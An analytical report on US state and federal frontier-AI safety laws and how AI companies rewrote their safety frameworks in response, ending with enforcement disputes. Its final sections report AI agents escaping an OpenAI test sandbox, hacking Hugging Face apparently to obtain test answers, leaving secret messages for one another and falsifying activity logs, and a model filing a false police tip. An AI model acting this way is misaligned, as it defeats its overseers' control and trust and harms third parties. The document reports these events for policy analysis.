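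From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later, a company must hire an outside auditor every year. The company chooses the auditor, and the state doesn't license or appoint auditors. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't make payment depend on the results. But the company can pick a different auditor the next year, so an auditor who wants repeat business has some reason to be lenient.

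The auditor then gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the company published with redactions. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and sign a confidentiality agreement, and can restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect valuable secrets from theft, but they could also make it harder for the auditor to check one document against another.

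The auditor then writes a report on whether the company has "substantially complied" with the section of the law on frameworks and transparency. The report must describe any material departures and the reasons for them, and recommend improvements. It must also assess the internal controls, including whether the company has given senior staff real authority to carry out the requirements. The report sets out the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor signs it to certify the results.

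Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency, which administers the law. If officials ask for access to the report, the company may redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must keep a full copy for as long as it offers a frontier model and for five years afterward.

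A company that skips the audit can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. The law sets no penalty for receiving a bad report and doesn't require the company to follow the auditor's recommendations. But the attorney general could use the report as evidence in a lawsuit over the underlying violations.

### Why the audit is procedural

The auditor checks whether the company wrote and followed its framework and published the required reports. As METR points out, the law does not direct the auditor to assess whether a model is safe. Crowell & Moring describe the auditors as "examining model risks and mitigations", which is broader than the task the law gives them.

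Alder, the more cautious of the two hypothetical companies, promised 100 hours of outside testing and released its model after 40. An auditor in Illinois would compare the promise with the records and report the difference. Birch's auditor would find that Birch had followed its framework exactly, and could certify this without assessing whether the threshold was sensible. American meat inspectors also checked only whether plants followed their hazard plans, though they generally lacked the expertise to judge a plan's design. The Illinois auditors should have access to such expertise, but the law doesn't require them to use it to judge a framework's design.

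The audit may still involve safety in one case, because the section the auditor checks also bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If Birch had announced that its model gave no meaningful help with biological weapons, the auditor would see the test in which graduates' success tripled and might have to report the announcement as a violation. Birch could still decide that the risk was acceptable, since the auditor would be judging only whether Birch had described it honestly.

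The requirement adds less for G42 and Anthropic, which had already promised similar reviews, than for OpenAI, which had not.

The thoroughness of the audits will depend on a profession that hardly exists yet. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but those standards developed mainly for financial accounts. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, lists certified assessors among the things still needed for frontier AI. MultiState notes that the 2028 start date leaves about a year and a half to develop the expertise. The first auditors will probably have considerable influence over what "substantially complied" means in practice.

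Illinois's law does more to check frameworks than to determine their content. It requires them to cover the same topics as California's law does, but companies set the standards and can revise their frameworks on the same terms as in California. The state's emergency agency will recommend updates to the law from 2029, but it has no general power like New York's to write rules on what companies must disclose. Neither the agency nor the auditor can reject a framework as too weak, and only the attorney general can sue a company for breaking its framework. The audit makes broken promises more likely to be discovered, which gives companies another reason to promise only what they are sure to do.

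### OpenAI's plan for a national standard

OpenAI did not endorse SB 53 in 2025, but it endorsed SB 315, which it called "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country". By then it had a plan that depended on such laws, which it calls "reverse federalism": states copy one another until their laws amount to a national standard, which Congress can then adopt.

In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, names three elements that states should share: a public framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He treats other provisions as things legislators add "to secure the votes needed for passage". He also warns against "mission creep", in which states take on national security decisions or highly technical reviews that federal experts could do better.

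The practical case for the plan is that fifty different definitions of a frontier model would cost companies money without making anyone safer, and that few states could match the federal government's expertise or its access to classified information. But the plan discourages any state from doing more than the others. If each state copies the last, companies will keep setting their own thresholds everywhere until Congress changes that.

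OpenAI had published a blueprint for the federal part of the plan on 2 June 2026. According to a clause-by-clause analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, Congress would write the state laws into federal law and then override the states. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have to evaluate frontier models before release, but it could not block a release, and a company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. No official would have to approve a company's thresholds or its decision to release.

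The Institute mainly worries that Congress could override state laws immediately, while CAISI would need years to develop tests for dangers such as loss of control. In the meantime, the country might have neither working state laws nor a working federal system.

Eight days after OpenAI published its proposal, Anthropic published a different one, for a testing system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. A company could still write its own framework, but whether it could sell the model would depend on the government's test.

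### Who would set the content under the pending bills

A Massachusetts bill would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess the catastrophic risks their models pose, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. The Illinois auditors check procedures and don't have to assess those risks. Under the Massachusetts proposal as reported, no public body would set or approve the content of a framework. The bill was a proposal in the state Senate at the time of that report.

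The federal government at first tried to limit state regulation of AI. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impeded a "minimally burdensome national standard". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned that the order could affect both California's law and New York's.

In July 2026 members of both parties introduced a bill that would let a federal official set minimum requirements for frameworks. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored it and that the Democrat Lori Trahan was among the cosponsors. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would set the requirements within 180 days and review them every year. No state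 official has a power this broad. The bill also copied the Illinois audit almost word for word, an example of reverse federalism, in which state laws become the model for federal law.

The July text went further for the largest developers. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years would have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Under Secretary. The organisation would judge at least every six months whether the company's framework and safeguards were adequate. To get a licence, it would have to show the Under Secretary how it planned to make these judgements.

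Under the July text, adequacy depends on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a company expects a model to bring $50 billion in benefits and sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will cause $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the model passes easily. Much would depend on who estimated the benefits and the probability, and a cautious regulator might find a 1 in 1,000 chance far too high. Still, the test would be a public standard, which the three state laws lack.

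Eleven AI bills in Congress got through committee during the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and two stronger proposals have appeared. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared the three on 4 December, when none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Unlike OpenAI's blueprint, they would not override stronger state laws.

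The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of these federal proposals and contains no binding federal safety standards. Officials might still keep their say over what frameworks contain, because minimum requirements for a document differ from a safety standard for a model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the government's approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast a model's capabilities grow. Under either of the latter two proposals, officials could judge a model directly. A company might then have to delay a release that its own framework allowed, and it would probably rewrite its thresholds to match what the regulator accepted.

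The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the states' more limited approach, arguing that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. This is a strong argument against writing particular tests into a statute, but it is weaker against the July FRONTIER text, which would let an official update the requirements every year.

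The executive branch may get frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors before Congress or Illinois does. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's AI task force, the SI Force, has told developers to do so by 31 December 2026, a year before the Illinois requirement begins.

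## How companies rewrote their frameworks once laws applied

According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all issued fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, although some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who makes decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote separate documents to meet the legal requirements, while Google DeepMind and Meta revised their existing frameworks.

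### What the law added at OpenAI

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework shortly before the EU made it compulsory to cover that risk. In February 2025, in an update for the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) still listed persuasion among the dangers it evaluated. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework removed it in April, although the company's recent models had reached "medium" risk in that area, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The same revision moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of "research categories", which OpenAI studies without setting High or Critical thresholds. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, Fortune (2025) reported, but he was glad overall that OpenAI had updated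 the document.

Three months later the Code of Practice required its signatories, including OpenAI, to assess the risks of manipulation and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 covers these risks again. OpenAI uses it as its legal framework in California and as the public summary of its EU framework.

| | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
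|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Thresholds | High and Critical for each risk | Three tiers for each risk except manipulation, which has none |
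| At the most dangerous level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Continue if the remaining risk is acceptable |
| If a rival has weaker safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own, on conditions | No provision |
| Reviews | Risk categories "periodically" | Whole framework at least once a year |

Many of the definitions in the new document come from the laws. OpenAI's description of loss of control includes conduct that would be "murder, assault, extortion, or theft" if a human did it, which follows California's definition of catastrophic risk. Its description of cyber risk repeats the Code's phrase about lowering "the barriers to entry for malicious actors".

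But OpenAI took most of the thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks from its own earlier text. The second tier for weapons has almost the same wording as the High threshold for biology in OpenAI's 2025 framework, and the third repeats the Critical threshold. The top cyber tier also repeats the old Critical threshold for cyber. The Code requires "measurable" tiers, and OpenAI now calls its cyber tiers "measurable thresholds", but the descriptions are hardly easier to measure than in 2025.

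The new document lowers the bar for harm from thousands of deaths to 51, but its second weapons tier still starts at the same level of ability as the old High threshold. The lower bar therefore changed less than it might seem to.

The law put manipulation back into a framework, but this also changed little in practice, because OpenAI responded mostly with monitoring it was already doing. When OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, it planned to keep monitoring its products for influence operations. In 2026, it described monitoring after release as probably the best response to manipulation, and called its approach "exploratory". The Code requires tiers for manipulation as well, so the published document, which has none, seems to fall short. OpenAI may have included them in the full version that signatories must send to the AI Office.

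The tiers for loss of control add more, because in 2025 OpenAI listed long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards only as research categories. The new second tier describes a model that can reliably evade detection, even when people monitor its written reasoning, and the third describes one that can acquire resources against active countermeasures. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory too. Its most measurable threshold in this area stayed in the older document, which rates a model Critical for self-improvement if the model lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months.

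The law also brought new procedures. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees risk for EU purposes, and OpenAI must publish material changes to its framework, with reasons, within 30 days. The Code requires outside evaluators for most new models, but OpenAI writes only that it "may solicit" their input.

### One document for regulators and another for decisions

OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach and the newer document as applying it to particular legal duties. The distinction matters for Astra because OpenAI made its finding about Astra's cyber abilities "under our Preparedness Framework". Astra would also fall into the newer framework's top cyber tier, which is worded the same way, but that tier has no rule to halt development. The newer framework also applies mainly to models that OpenAI has already released.

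If OpenAI had gone on training Astra without specifying any Critical safeguards, it would have broken the Preparedness Framework. But California's duty to comply applies to the company's separate legal framework, and the Attorney General would have had trouble finding a rule in that document that OpenAI had broken. The state could have argued that the Preparedness Framework is partly binding too, because OpenAI writes that the two documents "together" describe its practices. And if OpenAI had falsely claimed to be following the Preparedness Framework, it might have broken the ban on misleading statements.

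Companies have reasonable grounds for keeping two documents. Their lawyers will want to leave ambitious promises out of a document that can lead to fines, and a separate voluntary policy can include them. OpenAI also points out that its voluntary framework can use its own definitions of catastrophic risk.

The drawback is that the public may judge a company by its stricter promises when the state can enforce only the looser ones. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, makes this criticism of Anthropic in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The Midas Project also alleges that OpenAI has failed to follow its Preparedness Framework.

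### Anthropic's compliance document and its promise to pause

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. It covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI, and loss of control. Anthropic said it would use this document for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and reflect what the company thought best practice should be. Gallagher calls the compliance document "significantly thinner" than the voluntary one because it defines tiers of risk without committing Anthropic to particular safeguards at each tier.

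The compliance document, though, now covers a broader range of risks than Anthropic's voluntary policy. In December 2025, METR listed cyber operations and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the risks that the voluntary policy covered. By July 2026, that policy had thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but none for cyberattacks or for radiological and nuclear weapons. The law may have kept these omitted risks in a document that Anthropic has to follow. Anthropic may also have felt free to narrow its voluntary policy because the compliance document covered the rest.

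Anthropic had been revising its voluntary policy before any of these laws took effect. In March 2025 it dropped its commitment to define tests for the next safety level by the time it had models at the current one, saying this commitment added "unnecessary complexity". It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Four months later the Code made a version of the old rule compulsory. In May 2025 Anthropic also narrowed its level 3 security standard, which no longer covers sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that outsiders were more likely to misuse one by getting past its safeguards.

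The largest change came on 24 February 2026, eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. In version 3.0, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause whenever safeguards were not ready with commitments that depend on competitors. They apply mainly to models that could automate AI research:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay development and release until it has a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained.
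- If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match them, and delay until it does.
- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to equal it, but won't necessarily delay.

The company may still pause in other circumstances, as it clarified in April, but it doesn't promise to.

Anthropic attributed the change to competition. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting they had them could force a ruinous slowdown. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. GovAI thought it better for the company to be honest about its limits than to keep a promise it would not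 follow in practice, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

None of these reasons involves the new laws, which neither required nor prevented the change. In December, Anthropic had written that SB 53 would prevent companies from abandoning such commitments "quietly later". It abandoned this one openly, and the promise was in a document that California doesn't enforce. Even if the promise had been in the compliance framework, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing the new text and a justification. The Code's weaker rule on acceptable risk still applies to the company.

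Anthropic's rewrite added some commitments that no law requires. The company now publishes a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including whether their benefits justify that risk. If a report covers a model that could automate AI research, and Anthropic has withheld important information from the public version, outside reviewers must examine the private version and publish their opinion of its reasoning. This review goes deeper than the procedural audit in Illinois.

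Later revisions also loosened some rules and tightened others. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. Anthropic had required that all staff with regular clearance receive a completely unredacted report, but in July it lowered the minimum to 200 employees because some material had become too sensitive to share widely. The July version also requires Anthropic to disclose when it has redacted something from the public report.

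### Google DeepMind's single framework

Google DeepMind has kept to one document. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a GovAI researcher, tentatively welcomes this and considers the separate documents at OpenAI and Anthropic unnecessary.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published on 22 September 2025, introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation, according to AiNews' *DeepMind Expands Frontier Safety Framework With New AI Risk Domains*. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and so cause severe harm. The Code had made manipulation a required subject two months earlier, but Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), who announced Version 3.0 for the company, described it as building on work with outside experts. Google calls its threshold exploratory,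 but it did publish one, which OpenAI did not do under the same Code.

The evidence of legal influence is stronger for version 3.1, of 17 April 2026. Google previously recommended RAND's security level 2 for models that reach its misuse thresholds. It now recommends "Security Level 2+", which adds defences against insiders and "well-resourced non-state external actors", the two groups that the Code requires every signatory to defend against. Google DeepMind and OpenAI also both refer to hardening "interface-access to unreleased model parameters", and both call the last step of their risk assessment an "acceptance determination". The two companies are unlikely to have chosen such awkward phrases independently, and the Code is the most likely common source.

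Google also introduced lower thresholds for harm that is "significant" but not "severe". One applies to weapons, and another to models that could notice how people are monitoring them and get around basic oversight. California's definition of a catastrophe, which starts at just over 50 deaths, may have given Google a reason to add these thresholds. But Google doesn't define either term, so outsiders can't tell whether it would count 50 deaths as significant, severe or neither.

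Google's new section on governance is probably a response to the law, since both California and the Code require companies to cover the subject. The section is a single paragraph that mentions clearly allocated responsibilities and "escalation procedures", but the GovAI commentary points out that it doesn't identify who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. That may be enough for California, but New York's requirement for detail could make the section harder to defend from January 2027.

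Google's framework also still lets it consider competitors' models when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. If other public models are equally capable and have few safeguards, Google's own release would add less danger. OpenAI left its comparable clause out of its legal document. Both companies signed the same Code and are subject to the same Californian law, so the difference reflects their own choices. Google requires safeguards against misuse before an external release, but not for internal use or further development.

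### Meta and xAI

Meta is a useful comparison because it did not sign the Code. Version 1.1 of its *Frontier AI Framework*, written in line with the Seoul commitments, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Version 2, renamed the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, adds loss of control. Meta announced it on 8 April 2026 together with a safety report on its Muse Spark model, according to CalcSnippets' *Meta’s Advanced AI Scaling Framework Is a Sign That Frontier Labs Are*.

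This fits what each law requires. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control, and Meta added that risk. Only the Code requires companies to assess manipulation. Meta, which did not sign the Code, left manipulation out, while OpenAI and Google, which signed, cover it. But four companies are a small sample, and there are exceptions. Anthropic also signed the Code, but did not mention manipulation when it announced its compliance framework. Meta's three areas also leave out nuclear and radiological weapons, which California's definition includes.

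xAI fits the pattern less well. Its framework of August 2025 banned the release of any model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty, Gallagher reports. But xAI dropped its draft's capability thresholds in the same month that the EU's duties began to apply, even though the Code, which it signed, bases tiers on what a model is able to do.

### Changes the law required and changes it allowed

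| Change | What the law did |
|---|---|
| OpenAI covers manipulation and nuclear and radiological weapons in its legal document (May 2026) | The Code requires signatories to assess them |
| OpenAI includes harms above 50 deaths or $1 billion (May 2026) | California's definition requires it |
| OpenAI leaves its rule on halting development out of its legal document (May 2026) | California allows it; the Code requires acceptable risk |
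| Anthropic drops its unconditional promise to pause (February 2026) | California allows it; the Code requires acceptable risk |
| Google strengthens its security standard (April 2026) | The Code requires defences against insiders and non-state attackers |
| Google adds thresholds for smaller harms (April 2026) | No law clearly requires them at this level |
| Google adds a paragraph on governance (April 2026) | California and the Code require the subject |
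| Meta adds loss of control (April 2026) | California's definition includes it |

The legally required changes mostly concern which risks a company covers, its security and its procedures. Companies used the freedom the law left them to rewrite their rules for stopping work, which are potentially the most expensive to follow.

### Other possible causes

A change that matches a legal requirement may still have another cause. Models became much more capable between 2025 and 2026, and Meta or Google might have added loss of control or tests for stealth to their frameworks even without California's law. Companies also borrow from each other. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework links to Anthropic's announcement of its compliance framework as one of the sources that informed it.

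The date of a revision is only a rough guide to whether a law prompted it, because companies could read drafts of the Code and the Californian bill well before either was final. A company might have tightened its framework early to prepare for a rule, or loosened it early to carry fewer promises into a legal document. OpenAI had been planning its April 2025 revision since at least February, and it did not connect the removal of persuasion with the law in its stated reasons.

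The companies' own explanations don't always make clear why a framework changed. Stelling and colleagues warned in 2025 that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weakened commitment without a record of changes and the reasons for them. Anthropic gives reasons for most of its revisions. Google's list of changes for version 3.1 mostly omits the reasons, although California requires a published justification for material changes. A company that does give reasons has an interest in choosing ones that regulators and customers will like.

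A new passage in a framework may also describe an old practice. Anthropic wrote that much of its compliance framework reflected what it had been doing for years, and OpenAI wrote its document partly to record "current technical and organizational processes". If Google already checked the backgrounds of staff who handled model weights, for example, its new security standard put an existing practice in writing.

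A better test would compare these companies with others that have similar models but no legal duties. Few such companies exist, because the laws were written to cover nearly every frontier developer. For the companies that signed the Code, the fullest evidence is in the unredacted frameworks they must send to the AI Office, but the public cannot read those frameworks.

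## The first alleged violations and the limits of enforcement

California's duty to follow a published framework had applied for less than six weeks when the Midas Project, the watchdog group that graded the Seoul signatories, accused OpenAI of violating it. OpenAI's models later broke into another company's systems, and state officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report it. The Midas Project then made further allegations in September 2026.

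### GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold, but wrote in the model's system card that it was "activating the associated safeguards".

The dispute was about which safeguards the framework required. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes them as including protections against misalignment, designed to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI had not yet published its separate legal framework, so the law presumably required it to follow the Preparedness Framework.

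OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but called the wording "ambiguous". According to the system card, the extra safeguards were needed only if High cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI's internal experts had judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, but the company had no definitive test for it and relied on indirect ones. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

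Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher reports that Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion. OpenAI also acknowledged in the system card that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. Calvin and Adler had criticised OpenAI before, so they were not neutral, but OpenAI conceded that other readings were possible when it called the text ambiguous.

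OpenAI therefore interpreted the rule as containing a condition and also decided whether the model met it. The company could also have lawfully rewritten the rule before the release. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

A court might have rejected OpenAI's reading. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. But SB 53 doesn't require them to treat frameworks this way, and a judge might hesitate to fine a company for breaking an unclear rule. The Attorney General's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation. Gallagher adds that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model goes on sale. A ruling after release might come too late to matter much, since by June OpenAI had already released a preview of GPT-5.6.

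### Google's "material" improvement and xAI's 50% limit

The Midas Project also questioned Google's conduct that month. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". On 12 February Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

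Google first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations therefore still applied. It later said it had also run further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. The framework's wording allows Google to argue that a higher score on reasoning puzzles is not "material" to the dangers the framework covers, though that would be hard to argue when the score almost tripled.

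A numerical threshold is clearer, but it may still be uncertain which models it covers. In August 2025, before California's law took effect, xAI set its limit of 50% on MASK, the honesty test. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that loss of control is arguably a greater risk in a model that acts on its own, as coding models often do.

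### The missing risk tiers

The September allegations concerned OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which it had published in May to meet its legal duties. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had published no risk tiers for its GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or Astra in September. The models' system cards also had no sections matching the framework's four risks. The Midas Project was most concerned about loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI did apply to these models, has no assessment for it.

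OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law. As in May, it called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

In the newer framework, OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it called most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory". It also wrote that it publishes "details of these assessments" when a model launches, but did not explicitly promise to publish the tier. OpenAI could therefore argue that it had assigned tiers privately, or that assigning one for loss of control was not yet practicable.

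But elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI states without this qualification that it reviews the tiers for every risk when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it did this for Astra, it had presumably assigned a tier, which would be one of the most basic details to publish; otherwise, it skipped a step in its own framework. The omission matters less for cyberattacks, because Astra's published Critical rating has the same definition as the top cyber tier, but readers had no comparable rating for loss of control.

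The state could also rely on the law's own requirement to publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, including those for loss of control. OpenAI can't remove this duty by rewording its framework, but the law doesn't require the summary to include a tier or take any particular form.

Johnston told Forlini that it was "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". The dispute shows that companies also choose how easily outsiders can catch them breaking those rules. If OpenAI had promised to publish four tier ratings with every system card, anyone could have checked whether it did. Instead, a court would have to decide what "practicable" and "details" mean. If the court counted each of the three releases as one violation, OpenAI would face a maximum fine of $3 million.

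### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off some of their usual safeguards and confined them to an isolated computing environment. AI agents running on the models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents were involved and that the intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days.

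Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down. It announced the breach on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI confirmed that its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, were responsible. The agents had accessed five customer datasets, but nobody was injured.

The incident revived the February dispute. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that some experts again questioned whether OpenAI had the misalignment safeguards its Preparedness Framework required, this time for "large-scale internal deployment". Running hundreds of agents seems large-scale, but OpenAI could argue that a test is not a deployment.

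The security measures listed in OpenAI's legal framework also include the statement that "model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models run in isolation with limited outgoing connections. The escape broke this commitment if OpenAI promised that the sandbox would work, but not if it promised only to have one, which it did. OpenAI has another possible defence, because the framework applies mainly to released models and the one that escaped was unreleased.

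In a multistate letter to OpenAI on 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) criticised the company for failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated. This criticism concerns the care OpenAI took, regardless of what its framework said.

### Why the incident fell below the reporting threshold

Six days later, California legislators held a hearing on the hack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The office later added that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

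The problem is the definition of a critical safety incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that the laws in California, New York and Illinois define the term identically and list four kinds of incident. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face incident caused no harm on that scale.

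The fourth kind requires no injury or damage. The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Arnold and Llerena thought the first condition might apply, since the agents had got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But when they wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had hidden what they were doing. The evidence strengthened in late August, when the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that agents had left secret messages for each other and falsified parts of their activity logs. Snow had given his view before that report came out.

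The second condition is also arguable. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and their reading fits the text better, because the law excludes only evaluations meant to produce the deceptive behaviour in question. OpenAI had designed the test to bring out hacking skills on set tasks, not to see whether its models would deceive the company and attack a stranger.

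Arnold and Llerena considered the third condition the hardest to meet. The incident showed that models could hack without supervision, but almost any gain in ability adds some risk, and a break-in with limited damage is far less serious than a mass-casualty event. One could reply that hundreds of agents escaping their developer's control is exactly the kind of warning the clause is meant to catch. They conclude only that the laws "arguably" don't cover the incident, while Snow spoke as if the matter were clear.

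They also object that the clause requires a company to send details only if an incident already meets its conditions, although officials need those details to judge whether a model was deceptive or the risk had increased. Even then, the company can send little more than a date and a short summary. New York's shorter deadline would not have helped, because it doesn't apply to incidents outside the definition.

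This vagueness is in the statute, so OpenAI could not settle its meaning alone. The Office of Emergency Services gave its own interpretation, and a court could disagree with that interpretation. But OpenAI decided first whether the incident was reportable, and it knew far more about what had happened than the officials did. In its framework, OpenAI promised to report incidents when the law required it and otherwise to consider whether outreach was "advisable".

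Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

OpenAI also limited the outside investigation. METR and Redwood Research could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked, how extensive the security failures were, or how effectively it had responded. Their report was useful for understanding what the agents did, but it could not show whether OpenAI had followed its framework.

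Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed, would have covered the incident. A spokesperson for the governor answered that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

On 21 August OpenAI publicly asked California to toughen SB 53, which it had declined to support a year earlier. It was the first major AI company to call for changes to the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor frontier models for potentially serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to set stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

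These amendments would have given the state more influence over company practice than most of SB 53 does, because they would have required a specific safeguard that a company could not remove by rewriting its framework.

But OpenAI also proposed defining a serious incident as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information, which closely matched the incident OpenAI had just had. Anthropic later disclosed that one of its models had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website. That would probably fall outside the definition, because sending a tip through a public form doesn't expose confidential information. Hugging Face's chief executive had called for companies to be forced to disclose such hacks, but the news accounts of OpenAI's request describe a duty to monitor and don't make clear whether companies would have to disclose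 what they found.

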